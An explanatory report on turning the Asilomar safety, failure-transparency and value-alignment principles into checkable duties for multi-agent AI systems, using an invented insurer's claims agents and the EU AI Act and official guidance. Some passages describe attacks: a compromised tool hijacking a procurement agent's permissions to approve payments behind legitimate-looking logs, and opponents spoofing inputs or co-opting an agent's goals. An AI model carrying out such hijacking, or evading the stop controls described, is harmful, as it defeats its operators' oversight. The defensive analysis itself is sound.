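# Engineering duties for developers of multi-agent AI systems: safety, failure transparency and value alignment

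## The three principles and the systems they apply to

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). They came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, held at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in California on 5–8 January 2017. Three of them directly concern engineering work: principle 6 on safety, 7 on failure transparency and 10 on value alignment. All three apply to "AI systems", which the list does not define. Developers now build systems from several AI agents that pass work to one another, and when such a system does harm, the cause may not lie in any single agent.

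### How the list came about

More than 100 AI researchers, economists, lawyers, philosophers and others attended the Asilomar meeting. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers developed the principles. They collected views from existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, looked for overlap, and condensed the result into a draft list. They surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the draft heavily. At the meeting, small groups reviewed the list, added several principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then polled all the attendees on every version and kept only the principles that at least 90% supported. The list became an open letter, which 5,720 people have signed.

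A 90% threshold favours wording that people with different views can interpret differently. At least one participant, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, saw this as an advantage. When the technology site Gizmodo suggested to him that the call for "beneficial intelligence", another item on the list, was vague, he said he hoped people would interpret it in many ways. Gizmodo also pointed out that the list had no provision for enforcement or updates, so a developer could ignore it without consequence. The ethicist Patrick Lin, who attended, replied that norms can shape behaviour without legal penalties. Still, the principles are not binding unless a law, standard or contract makes them so.

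### What the three principles require

Principle 6 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) requires AI systems to be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". On a plain reading, the qualification applies only to verification, so a developer who cannot prove that a system is safe still has to make it safe. "Secure" means that developers must guard against attackers as well as accidents. Because the obligation lasts for the system's "operational lifetime", even a good test before release covers only the start of it.

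Principle 7 reads: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." It applies once harm has happened, but developers have to record events while the system is running, since unrecorded events can't be reconstructed later. The principle doesn't specify who should be able to find out the cause (the developer, a regulator, the injured person) or how deep the explanation has to go.

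Principle 10 covers only "highly autonomous" systems. It says developers should design these so that "their goals and behaviors can be assured to align with human values" for as long as they operate. Because it has no "where feasible" qualifier, it appears to be the most demanding of the three. Francesca Rossi, a signatory who was then a researcher at IBM, thought it too narrow and wanted it to also cover systems that work closely with people, even where a human makes the final decision. Lin complained to Gizmodo that the attendees talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but very little about what those values are.

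The three principles do not specify who must act. Principle 9 comes closest, under which "designers and builders" of advanced AI share responsibility for the moral implications of its use and misuse. In practice, the work falls to the developer, who designs and builds the agents or the system that connects them, and the deployer, who puts the system to use and configures it for that use. One company can fill both roles.

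### Agents, and when several of them make one system

An agent is a language model with software around it that lets it act. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, divide that software into two parts. The harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to the model as new input. The scaffold supplies what the model acts with, such as tools, a memory, and access to files and services. Together they run a loop: the model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through a tool, observes what happened, and goes round again until it finishes. ("Plans" is shorthand. It means that the model produces text that would count as planning if a person had written it.)

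The loop separates an agent from simpler uses of a language model. A program that sends an insurance claim to a model and files the summary contains no agent. An agent given the same claim might look up the policy, find that the policy number is missing a digit, search by surname instead, and then write its assessment. Nobody specified those steps in advance, which makes agents useful but also hard to check.

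Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they can affect what each other does or knows. Reid and colleagues count any channel between agents as a link, such as a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both can edit. The agents may be copies of a single design, since each running copy, or instance, has its own context (the text the model currently has to work from) and behaves as a separate agent.

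*Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, uses a narrower definition, in which the agents have separate contexts and code coordinates them. The two definitions differ on agents that nobody meant to connect. Two office assistants that belong to different employees but edit the same calendar are a system under Reid and colleagues' definition, but probably not under Anthropic's. The wider definition suits safety work better because errors also spread through accidental connections.

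The Anthropic guide gives three reasons to split work among agents: material from one sub-task can clutter the context of the next, separate parts can run at the same time, and an agent with few tools picks the right one more reliably than an agent with forty. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. But each added agent is another possible point of failure, and multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as one agent on an equivalent task. Anthropic has also watched teams spend months on elaborate designs before finding that better instructions for a single agent did just as well.

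### An insurer as the example

Take an invented insurer that handles household claims with AI agents:

- An orchestrator receives each claim, divides the task and assigns the parts to the other agents.
- An intake agent reads the customer's form, letters and photographs and turns them into a claim record.
- An assessment agent compares the record with the policy and sets an amount.
- A fraud-check agent looks for signs that the claim is false.
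- Several payment agents, all instances of one design, pay the approved claims. They draw on one daily reserve, a fixed sum that the day's payments together must not exceed.

Real insurers have built or planned similar systems. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which went live in Australia in July 2025 and uses seven agents on claims of up to A$500 for food spoiled in a power cut. In under five minutes, the agents check cover, weather records and signs of fraud, and work out a payout. A person then makes the payment decision. According to iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process*, the Australian insurer Suncorp planned to put about five claims agents into production in June 2026, and wanted a person to review every claim that an agent would reject. That review protects customers from wrongful refusals but would not catch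 wrongful payments. The invented insurer goes further than either company because its payment agents pay approved claims without a person confirming each one.

The insurer's orchestrator is an agent, but an ordinary program can also direct agents, as workflow software does at Suncorp. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task, such as an extra payment agent that the orchestrator starts after a storm. Sub-agents depend heavily on the orchestrator's instructions. Anthropic found that each sub-agent in its research system needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. When the lead agent told its sub-agents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Small changes to the lead agent could also alter the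 sub-agents' behaviour in ways the engineers did not predict.

A handoff occurs whenever one agent passes work or information to another, as when the intake agent sends its claim record to the assessment agent. Some developers use the word more narrowly. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the documentation for the company's agent-building software, describes a handoff as a tool that the model calls to transfer a task, for instance to a refund agent. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this transfer, in which the specialist agent takes control, with an arrangement in which a manager agent calls on specialists and keeps control of the reply. Information can be lost between agents in both arrangements, so the broad sense is more useful for tracing failures.

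Delegation goes beyond a handoff because it also transfers authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines it as allocating a task together with authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. The intake agent hands over a record without granting any powers. The orchestrator delegates when it tells a payment agent to pay a claim and allows it to take the money from the reserve. The accountability part fits software poorly, though. Reid and colleagues note that an AI cannot answer for its actions or suffer a sanction, so a person or an organisation has to. That party is the principal, on whose behalf the agent acts. For all the agents in the example, the principal is the insurer, not the customers whose claims they handle.

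In this system, safety means, among other things, that the agents pay valid claims correctly and never overspend the reserve. A tester could give one payment agent a thousand sample claims and find that it checks the balance every time. But that test would not reveal the case where two payment agents read the same balance, each find enough money for their own claim, and both pay, possibly overspending the reserve. As Reid and colleagues put it, agents that are safe individually do not necessarily make a safe system.

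Failure transparency means that if the insurer wrongly refuses a claim, somebody can find out why. For example, the intake agent might enter the date of the customer's letter as the date of the storm. The assessment agent, reasoning correctly from that date, would then conclude that the policy had lapsed before the storm. Its log would show no mistake, so an investigator would have to compare the log with the intake agent's output and the original letter to find the cause.

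Value alignment can fail even when each agent's instructions are sensible on their own. The insurer tells the fraud-check agent to hold unusual claims and the orchestrator to close claims that have not moved for ten days. As a result, honest customers with unusual circumstances have their claims held and then closed. The insurer did not intend this, and reviewing either agent's instructions alone would probably not reveal the problem.

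### Who governs the agents

The insurer's options for dealing with such failures depend on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings according to the minimum governance shared by any two interacting agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent. It can set the rules, see all the records and switch anything off. A system still counts as singular governance when the organisation buys a model from a vendor, because Reid and colleagues treat the organisation and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent.

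Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or a platform operator sets. Each organisation still governs its own agents but cannot inspect or correct anyone else's.

*Open environments* have no common authority. An organisation may not know who runs the agent it is dealing with, or whether it is dealing with an agent. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any counterparty may be hostile.

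An organisation moves between these settings by choosing where to deploy, not by acquiring better technology, and it can also end up in another setting without noticing. Reid and colleagues use claims handling as an example of all three. An internal claims pipeline falls under singular governance. They list Allianz's Nemo under federated governance, among services whose customers have accepted the business's terms. A system that takes in documents which a stranger's agent may have written belongs to open environments. The insurer's software might be identical in each case, with only the person or agent sending in the claim being different. On the sales side, PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) reported in December that consumers have already begun sending their own agents to collect quotes, and that insurers are letting them in with conditions attached.

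Until the section "Duties when agents belong to different organisations", this report assumes singular governance, meaning that the insurer governs every agent in its system. It also assumes that the insurer's customers are people who fill in the forms themselves.

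## How a principle becomes a duty that can be checked

"Safe" is too general to test directly, but an engineer at the insurer can test whether two payment agents are able to spend the same money, and an auditor can ask to see the result. Turning the principle into that test takes several decisions, and the developer has to make nearly all of them because the principle doesn't specify the answers.

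### From principle to evidence

The developer first states a claim about this particular system that should be true if the principle holds. For principle 6, one such claim is that the payment agents never pay out more in a day than the reserve holds. This doesn't yet tell an engineer what to build, so the developer turns it into a requirement with specific conditions. In this case, payments made and payments in progress must together stay within the reserve, however many payment agents are running. A safeguard then enforces the requirement. It could be an ordinary program, outside the agents, that sets money aside for each payment before any agent can make it.

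The developer then needs evidence that the safeguard works. Suppose €500 remains in the reserve and two payment agents each hold an approved claim for €400. A tester releases both claims at the same moment, repeats this thousands of times with slightly different timing, and checks that exactly one payment goes through each time. Finally, a named person is responsible for the assertion that the safeguard works and has the authority to stop payments if the evidence shows otherwise, so that a failed test leads to action.

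The table applies these steps to one claim for each principle. The entries are invented, and a real system would need many more.

| Step | Safety (principle 6) | Failure transparency (principle 7) | Value alignment (principle 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about this system | The payment agents never pay out more in a day than the reserve holds. | The insurer can find out why the system refused any given claim. | The system does not turn down honest customers because their circumstances are unusual. |
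| Requirement | Payments made and in progress stay within the reserve, however many payment agents are running. | An investigator can trace every date and amount in a decision to the original document within two working days. | No claim closes during a fraud hold unless a person has reviewed it. The system refuses at most 1 in 200 honest claims, and unusual claims fare no worse than ordinary ones. |
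| Safeguard | A program outside the agents sets money aside for each claim before an agent can pay it. | Every handoff carries a reference to the source document, and the surrounding software records it in a log that the agents cannot change. | The claims software blocks closure during a hold and sends the claim to a member of staff. |
| Evidence | Repeated trials in which payment agents compete for the last of the reserve, and a daily comparison with the bank's records. | A drill in which staff plant errors in test claims and investigators have to find them. | A monthly check in which experienced assessors decide a random sample of claims again, without seeing what the agents decided. |
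| Who answers for it | Head of payments | Head of complaints | Director of claims |

The easiest mistake is to treat having a safeguard as evidence that it works. An insurer that keeps a log has not shown that anyone can use it to find a cause, which is why the middle column ends in a drill. A claim can also be too narrow, since the payment agents could keep to the reserve limit perfectly and still pay the wrong people. Somebody simply chose the figure of 1 in 200, although it looks as firmly based as the reserve limit.

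The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes a case study of a company called Dayos, which went through most of these steps for its own IT helpdesk. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of support ticket on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its AI agent now handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the fix. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A designated reviewer audits a sample of the fully automated tickets every two weeks.

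That covers the requirement, the safeguard and the person, but the evidence is weaker. The case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but not how often the agent was wrong, so an outsider can see that Dayos has a sensible process but can't tell how well it performs.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

How far a duty binds a company depends on where it comes from. A law binds everyone it covers, and an authority can penalise those who break it. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Official guidance isn't binding by itself, but a court or regulator may treat it as a sign of what a careful company would have done. A published principle has even less force. A contract can turn any of these into an obligation, and product liability law can make a company pay for damage no matter what guidance it followed.

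The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns much of principles 6 and 7 into law, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are stand-alone systems in sensitive areas listed in Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The others are products that EU product-safety law already covers, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products.

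Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the Act's word for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds agents for its own use is provider and deployer at once. Six articles matter most here:

- Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and act on them. It also has to test the system against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand.
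- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records should help people to recognise dangerous situations and to monitor the system in use.
- Article 13 concerns what the deployer needs to know. The provider has to supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities, limits and accuracy, and make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output.
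- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system, and they should be aware of their own tendency to trust it too much.
- Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness includes coping with errors that arise when the system interacts with people or with other systems.
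- Article 72 continues the work after release. Under the European Union's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), the provider must systematically collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, to check that it still meets the requirements. Where relevant, this includes its interaction with other AI systems.

A separate duty to report serious incidents, in Article 73, arises once something has gone badly wrong.

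Articles 9, 14, 15 and 72 of the EU AI Act turn the safety principle into legal duties, and Articles 12 and 13 do the same for failure transparency. None of these articles closely matches Principle 10, on value alignment. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, which legislators could agree on, but it does not require a system's goals to match human values in general.

The Act also has no separate category for agents, so a provider with five cooperating agents has to decide whether it has one system or five. If it documents five, each could pass its own assessment even though the double-spending problem arises when they interact. Articles 15 and 72 refer to other systems, which narrows this gap, but a provider who treats the whole group as one system avoids it.

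These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Omnibus didn't change the date for Article 72, which is in a different chapter. But Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until the later dates, so it has little practical effect before then. The Omnibus also replaced the planned binding template for the monitoring plan with a voluntary one, which the European Commission must publish as part of its guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline.

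The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market or in service before their deadline, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The design-change test will be awkward to apply to groups of agents, because replacing the model behind one agent leaves the system's arrangement unchanged but may change how all the other agents behave.

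The high-risk rules would probably not apply to the invented insurer, because it handles household claims and the insurance entry in Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The company could still use the six articles as a list of what legislators expect from riskier systems, but it would not be fined for failing to follow them.

### What official guidance adds

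Guidance covers some of what the law does not, but the documents disagree about how much agents should do. The most cautious is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced its release on 1 May. The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

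Much of the agencies' advice is specific enough to check. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and the system should refuse any agent that is not on a trusted register. Delegated authority should expire. Designers or operators, never the agents, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies sort these practices by stage. The advice on design is mainly for developers, the advice on development is mainly for developers and vendors, and the advice on deployment and operation is mainly for vendors and operators.

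One scenario in the guidance resembles the insurer's situation. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made every request. On a strict reading of this guidance, the insurer should not let its agents pay claims unattended, since they handle personal data and send out money.

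IMDA is more permissive. Its framework, now in version 1.5, appeared on 20 May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, with a further update on 5 June. It is voluntary and covers four areas:

- assessing the risks of a use and setting limits on the agents before building anything
- making people accountable, with clear responsibilities inside the company and with its suppliers
- technical controls, tests before release and monitoring afterwards
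- giving the people who use agents the information and training to do so responsibly.

For the first of these, IMDA lists factors that affect the impact of an error, such as access to sensitive data, the ability to change records and whether anyone can undo the action. It also lists factors that make an error more likely, such as the agents' freedom to choose their own steps, the difficulty of the task and the complexity of the system, including the number of agents that interact. Most of these factors raise the insurer's risk, and IMDA notes that ordinary fixed workflows suit some tasks better than agents. It also describes having a person approve only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. The insurer could let agents pay an €80 claim for spoiled food but require a person to approve one for €8,000. The security agencies would accept even the €80 payment only if they considered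 it low-risk, a term they leave each organisation to apply.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards instead of a general framework. In 2026, NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Related work includes a public consultation on agent security, which treated multi-agent threats as a distinct kind of risk, and a project on identifying agents and controlling what they may do. As of July 2026, NIST was still planning its reports on multi-agent threats. Engineers can use this work to see which questions NIST considers open, but they can't yet use it to show that a multi-agent system is safe.

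### Ten principles and the division of work

Much of this guidance overlaps, and researchers, AI companies and government bodies have tried to identify where. They met in Singapore in May 2026 at the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. In July, participants set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, drawn from laws, official guidance, research and developers' own practice. For each principle, they also described who should do what. The table lists the responsibilities of the agent developer and the deployer.

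| Principle | What it asks for | Agent developer's share | Deployer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent has only the access that its current task needs. | Limits permissions by task and checks tool access | Decides which actions need fresh permission |
| Traceable identity | People can establish which agent acted and on whose authority. | Builds the system of credentials | Manages the credentials and renews checks after changes |
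| Auditability | Authorised people can reconstruct what an agent did. | Builds the logging | Protects the logs and sets alerts |
| Validated deployment | Conditions for release reflect the agent's autonomy and the sensitivity of its work. | Builds the tests | Decides how much autonomy to grant |
| Adversarial resilience | The system can withstand, detect and recover from attacks. | Stages attacks on the agents | Tests its own tools and connections |
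| Multi-agent stability | Failures do not arise and spread through the agents' interactions. | Sets rules for delegation and shared information | Tests the agents together, even if each passed alone |
| Runtime assurance | An agent in use still behaves as it did when it passed its checks. | Protects the agent's memory and makes it possible to restore an earlier state | Sets the point at which to intervene |
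| Interruptibility | People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent, and it cannot interfere. | Builds stop controls outside the agent's reach | Decides when to use them |
| Legibility | People can understand how an agent reached a decision. | Builds explanations that a reviewer can follow | Chooses which decisions to flag to users |
| Human oversight | People make decisions at set points, according to the risk. | Builds the means of review and approval | Chooses the form of oversight for each kind of action |

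Model developers and cloud platforms have smaller roles. The model developer, which trains the underlying language model, has tasks under only two of the ten principles. It should test the model's resistance to attack before release. It should also supply reliable information about the model's origin and capabilities, and report any important change. Cloud platforms, which rent out the computers, have tasks under four. They provide isolated environments for the agents, tie credentials to those environments so that stolen ones don't work elsewhere, offer automated security scans, and clear each session's data when it ends.

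Suppose the insurer builds its own agents on a rented model and runs them on a cloud platform. It is then both agent developer and deployer, with work to do under all ten principles. It also operates the orchestrator, so it must keep records and human oversight consistent across all the agents. Using a well-tested model removes very little of this work. If the insurer bought finished agents instead, it would no longer have the agent developer's duties (the third column of the table) but would keep the deployer's (the fourth).

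Some tasks have no fixed owner. Monitoring for changes in behaviour has to run independently of the agents, but the developer, the platform or an outside party may provide it. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for reversing the effects of a bad action. That may be the deployer, the platform or both, and when it is both, each can easily leave the task to the other. If an insurer's payment agent sends money to the wrong account, the platform can restore yesterday's copy of the database, but only the insurer can ask the bank to recall the payment. The insurer has to name who is responsible in such cases beforehand.

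The participants called their findings exploratory and counted multi-agent stability among the newest of the ten principles. Their controls deal with agents that are compromised by attackers, misused by people or malfunctioning, but not with agents that work exactly as their engineers intended while pursuing the wrong goal, which is a major gap for value alignment. The insurer's fraud-check agent and orchestrator, which between them hold and then close honest claims, could still satisfy most of the table.

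### Are the principles too vague to bind engineers?

Turning principles into duties that can be checked is partly a response to an old complaint. AI ethics borrowed from medical ethics the habit of working from a few broad principles. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe a duty to the patient. They also have a long history of professional norms, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and bodies that can hold them to account. AI developers had none of these to the same degree, so agreement on principles could hide deep disagreement about what they meant.

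The psychologist Joshua Greene asked what "verifiably" means in principle 6. If nobody can say what would count as verification, the word adds nothing to "safe".

Defenders of principles can reply that principles were never meant to be sufficient on their own. Laws, standards and tests supply the missing content, as the table for the insurer does on a small scale. The EU's AI Act, for example, states requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies write detailed "harmonised" standards for them. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

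This reply works for the reserve, because the program that sets money aside is short and its rule is exact. Engineers may be able to prove mathematically that no order of events lets payments exceed the limit, provided that the agents have no other route to the money. Such a proof would satisfy the strictest meaning of "verifiably". Least privilege is nearly as easy to check, because an auditor can find out whether the intake agent can make payments by reading the list of tools it may use.

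Assertions about a language model's judgement are different, because testers can only sample its behaviour. Suppose the fraud-check agent wrongly holds a fraction *p* of honest claims. The chance that *n* independent trials reveal no error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the agent wrongly holds fewer than 1 in 10,000 honest claims, the insurer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without an error. The trials must also resemble the claims real customers will send, and a new model or a rewritten instruction can make the old results worthless. "Verifiably" here means statistical support under stated conditions, and a developer who uses the word should say which meaning applies.

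Duties are harder to check for groups of agents, since the conditions include what all the other agents are doing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider existing security evaluations so sensitive to small changes in wording and scenario that reliable validation is nearly impossible. They propose developing better evaluations, which implies that current tests cannot yet reliably make a principle specific enough to check.

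Standards are also late, which is one of the reasons the European Union gave for postponing the high-risk duties. Until they arrive, a provider has to decide what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is. Article 9 requires thresholds, but the provider chooses the numbers.

The reply partly answers Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine. Standards and tests are methods for turning principles into practice, though they are unfinished. From December 2027, some providers will be accountable under the AI Act in a way that was not possible in 2019. But neither the standards and tests nor the Act gives developers a shared aim or a duty to the people their systems affect. The insurer's engineers work for the insurer, which saves money when the system refuses a valid claim and the customer doesn't complain.

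This is why the value alignment column of the first table is the weakest. A standard could require the insurer to set a limit on wrongful refusals, publish it and measure its performance against it, but could hardly settle what the limit should be. A stricter limit means fewer honest customers are refused, but it lets more fraud through, and other customers pay for that in their premiums. The directors could choose a limit of 1 in 200 or 1 in 2,000, and engineers could write a test for either.

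## Finding the hazards that arise between agents

Safety work starts with hazard analysis, a search for failures that no single agent would produce on its own, because nobody can guard against a failure they haven't thought of. In a multi-agent system, a hazard can be anything about how the agents connect that could lead to harm, such as two payment agents reading the same balance.

A year before their report on governance settings, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, described six ways in which systems under one organisation's control tend to fail:

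- *Cascading reliability failures*: one agent makes an error, and others accept it and build on it.
- *Communication failures*: agents misinterpret, lose or ignore information.
- *Monoculture collapse*: agents that run on the same or similar models all make the same mistake.
- *Conformity bias*: agents reinforce one another's errors until a weak claim looks like a consensus.
- *Deficient theory of mind*: an agent acts on false assumptions about what the others know or will do.
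- *Mixed motives*: each agent pursues its own target at the expense of the whole.

A system with an orchestrator and specialist agents, like the insurer's, is most exposed to cascades, communication failures and monoculture. Reid and colleagues advise developers to find where a cascade could start by breaking a complete task into its parts and seeing which agents depend on which. Developers should also list the abilities each role needs, judge which errors would do the most damage, and look for jobs that only one agent can do. Their report does not cover the choice of safeguards, because that depends on the organisation. The procedure below adds that step and a set of questions to ask about each link.

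### Questioning each link

The developer first draws a diagram of the system that shows every agent, every channel between agents, and every resource that two or more agents can read or change. On the insurer's diagram, the orchestrator has a channel to each of the other agents, the claim record passes from the intake agent to the assessment and fraud-check agents, and the payment agents share the reserve. All the agents also read and write each claim's status in the claims database, which is easy to leave off the diagram because no agent sends the status to another.

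A missing link between agents can also be a hazard. In one of Reid and colleagues' invented examples, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro games consoles. The stock agent places a huge order while the pricing agent raises the price by 250%, and the consoles arrive just as customers stop buying. Both agents respond sensibly to the forecast, but neither takes account of what the other will do.

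For each link, the developer then asks what would happen if the information were wrong, missing, late or misread. Chemical engineers have long used a similar method, the hazard and operability study, in which they apply a fixed list of words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each part of a plant. The developer needs to ask about misreading separately because even an accurate message can mislead. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout.

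The developer next follows each possible fault through the system until it does harm or something stops it. It is useful to record how far and how quickly the harm could spread, and whether anyone could reverse it. Finally, the developer assigns a safeguard to each serious hazard and names a person responsible for it.

The table applies the questions to two of the insurer's links. The claim record is a message from one agent to another. The reserve balance is a shared resource through which the payment agents affect each other without exchanging messages.

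| Link | Question | What could happen | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim record, from intake agent to assessment agent | Wrong | The intake agent reads a repair quote of €1,050 as €10,500. | The insurer pays ten times the cost. The fraud-check agent works from the same record and sees nothing odd. | A separate program extracts the amount from the quote and stops the claim if the two figures differ. |
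| | Missing | The record omits a page on which the customer says another insurer has paid half. | The insurer pays the full amount. | Assessment can't start until the record accounts for every page received. |
| | Late | The customer sends a corrected quote after assessment has begun. | The payment follows the old quote. | Records carry version numbers, and the payment software refuses decisions based on an old version. |
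| | Misread | The intake agent marks the record "complete", meaning that every field has an entry. The assessment agent takes it to mean that someone has verified the documents. | Nobody verifies them. | The status field accepts only a few values, each with a written definition. |
| Reserve balance, shared by the payment agents | Wrong | The bank rejects a payment, but the balance still counts it as paid. | Valid claims wait although there is money for them. | The insurer compares the balance with the bank's records every hour. |
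| | Missing | A payment agent gets no confirmation, assumes that the payment failed and tries again. | The customer receives the money twice. | Each claim has one payment number, and the bank connection refuses to use it twice. |
| | Late | Two agents read the balance before either payment appears in it. | Together they overspend the reserve. | A program sets the money aside before an agent can pay. |
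| | Misread | The balance is 50,000 cents, and an agent reads it as €50,000. | The agent tries to make payments that the reserve can't cover. | The program, not the agent, compares each payment with the balance. |

A safeguard can share the weakness it guards against. If the program that extracts the repair quote uses the same language model as the intake agent, it may make the same mistake, and the two figures will agree. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical fraud-detection team of five agents, all variants of one model. All five miss the same new scheme, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

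A safeguard is also a new part of the system. If a program sets money aside for every payment, no customer gets paid when that program stops working. The developer therefore has to add the safeguard to the drawing and ask the same questions about its links.

### Failures in which every message is correct

Some systems fail even though the agents pass on accurate information in time and understand it correctly. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, examines agents that each try to raise a metric, a number that stands in imperfectly for what their owner actually wants. The paper predates today's language-model agents, but its five failure modes don't depend on the type of agent:

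- *Accidental steering*: several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. Fishing fleets in different regions might each take a modest catch and together cause the whole population to collapse.
- *Coordination failure*: agents clash although their goals are compatible. Research groups may spend so much effort competing for grants that less is left for the research.
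- *Adversarial optimisation*: an opponent exploits gaps in an agent's model of the world, as when a trader makes purchases to lure automated rivals into buying.
- *Input spoofing and filtering*: an opponent supplies false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides true evidence.
- *Goal co-option*: an opponent gains control of the computer system that an agent relies on and alters its objective, inputs or output.

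Manheim illustrates accidental steering with a small mathematical model. Each agent *i* controls one quantity, *x<sub>i</sub>*, and its metric is simply *x<sub>i</sub>*, so it does better by raising it. All the agents share one goal, *G*, which depends on the total and on a threshold *T*:

*G* = *a* + Σ*x<sub>i</sub>* if Σ*x<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *T*

*G* = *a* − Σ*x<sub>i</sub>* if Σ*x<sub>i</sub>* > *T*

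Here *a* is a constant. A higher total is better for everyone up to the threshold, but beyond it the whole total counts against the goal.

Suppose the insurer has four payment agents and scores each one on how many payments it sends per minute. The bank accepts up to ten payments a minute from one account. If more arrive, its security system rejects all of that minute's payments. The insurer gains a point for each customer paid and loses one for each rejected payment, so *a* = 0 and *T* = 10. The agents begin at two payments a minute, then move to three, one after another.

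| Payments per minute by each agent | Total | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3, 2, 2, 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3, 3, 3, 2 | 11 | −11 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | −12 |

When all four agents go from two payments a minute to three, each agent's own score rises from 2 to 3, but the shared goal falls from 8 to −12. The first two agents' extra payments raise the shared goal to 10, and the third agent's drops it to −11. A tester who speeds up only one agent would see the goal improve from 8 to 9 and might approve the change for all four.

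The model proves that agents can defeat a goal they all share without any malice, faulty message or software error. It assumes that each agent pursues its own score and can't see what the others are doing. If the agents could see the total and worked towards the shared goal, they would stop at ten. The model also assumes a sudden threshold, and it can't show how common such thresholds are.

Manheim notes that people often discover these limits only after a system has crossed one. The paper also gives a real example of simple agents getting out of control, though it shows a runaway loop rather than a threshold. Two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

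The safeguards in the table of links would not have prevented the insurer's problem. Twelve small payments could fit easily within the reserve, and every agent could read the balance correctly. The developer also has to ask what happens to each shared resource if every agent uses it more at the same time. In this case, a queue that releases at most ten payments a minute would be enough.

### Which failures can occur inside one company

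Accidental steering and coordination failure can easily occur among one company's own agents, because neither requires an outsider. The other three modes on Manheim's list involve an opponent. The insurer controls all its agents, but a fraudster can still send the intake agent a fake photograph or break into a tool the agents use.

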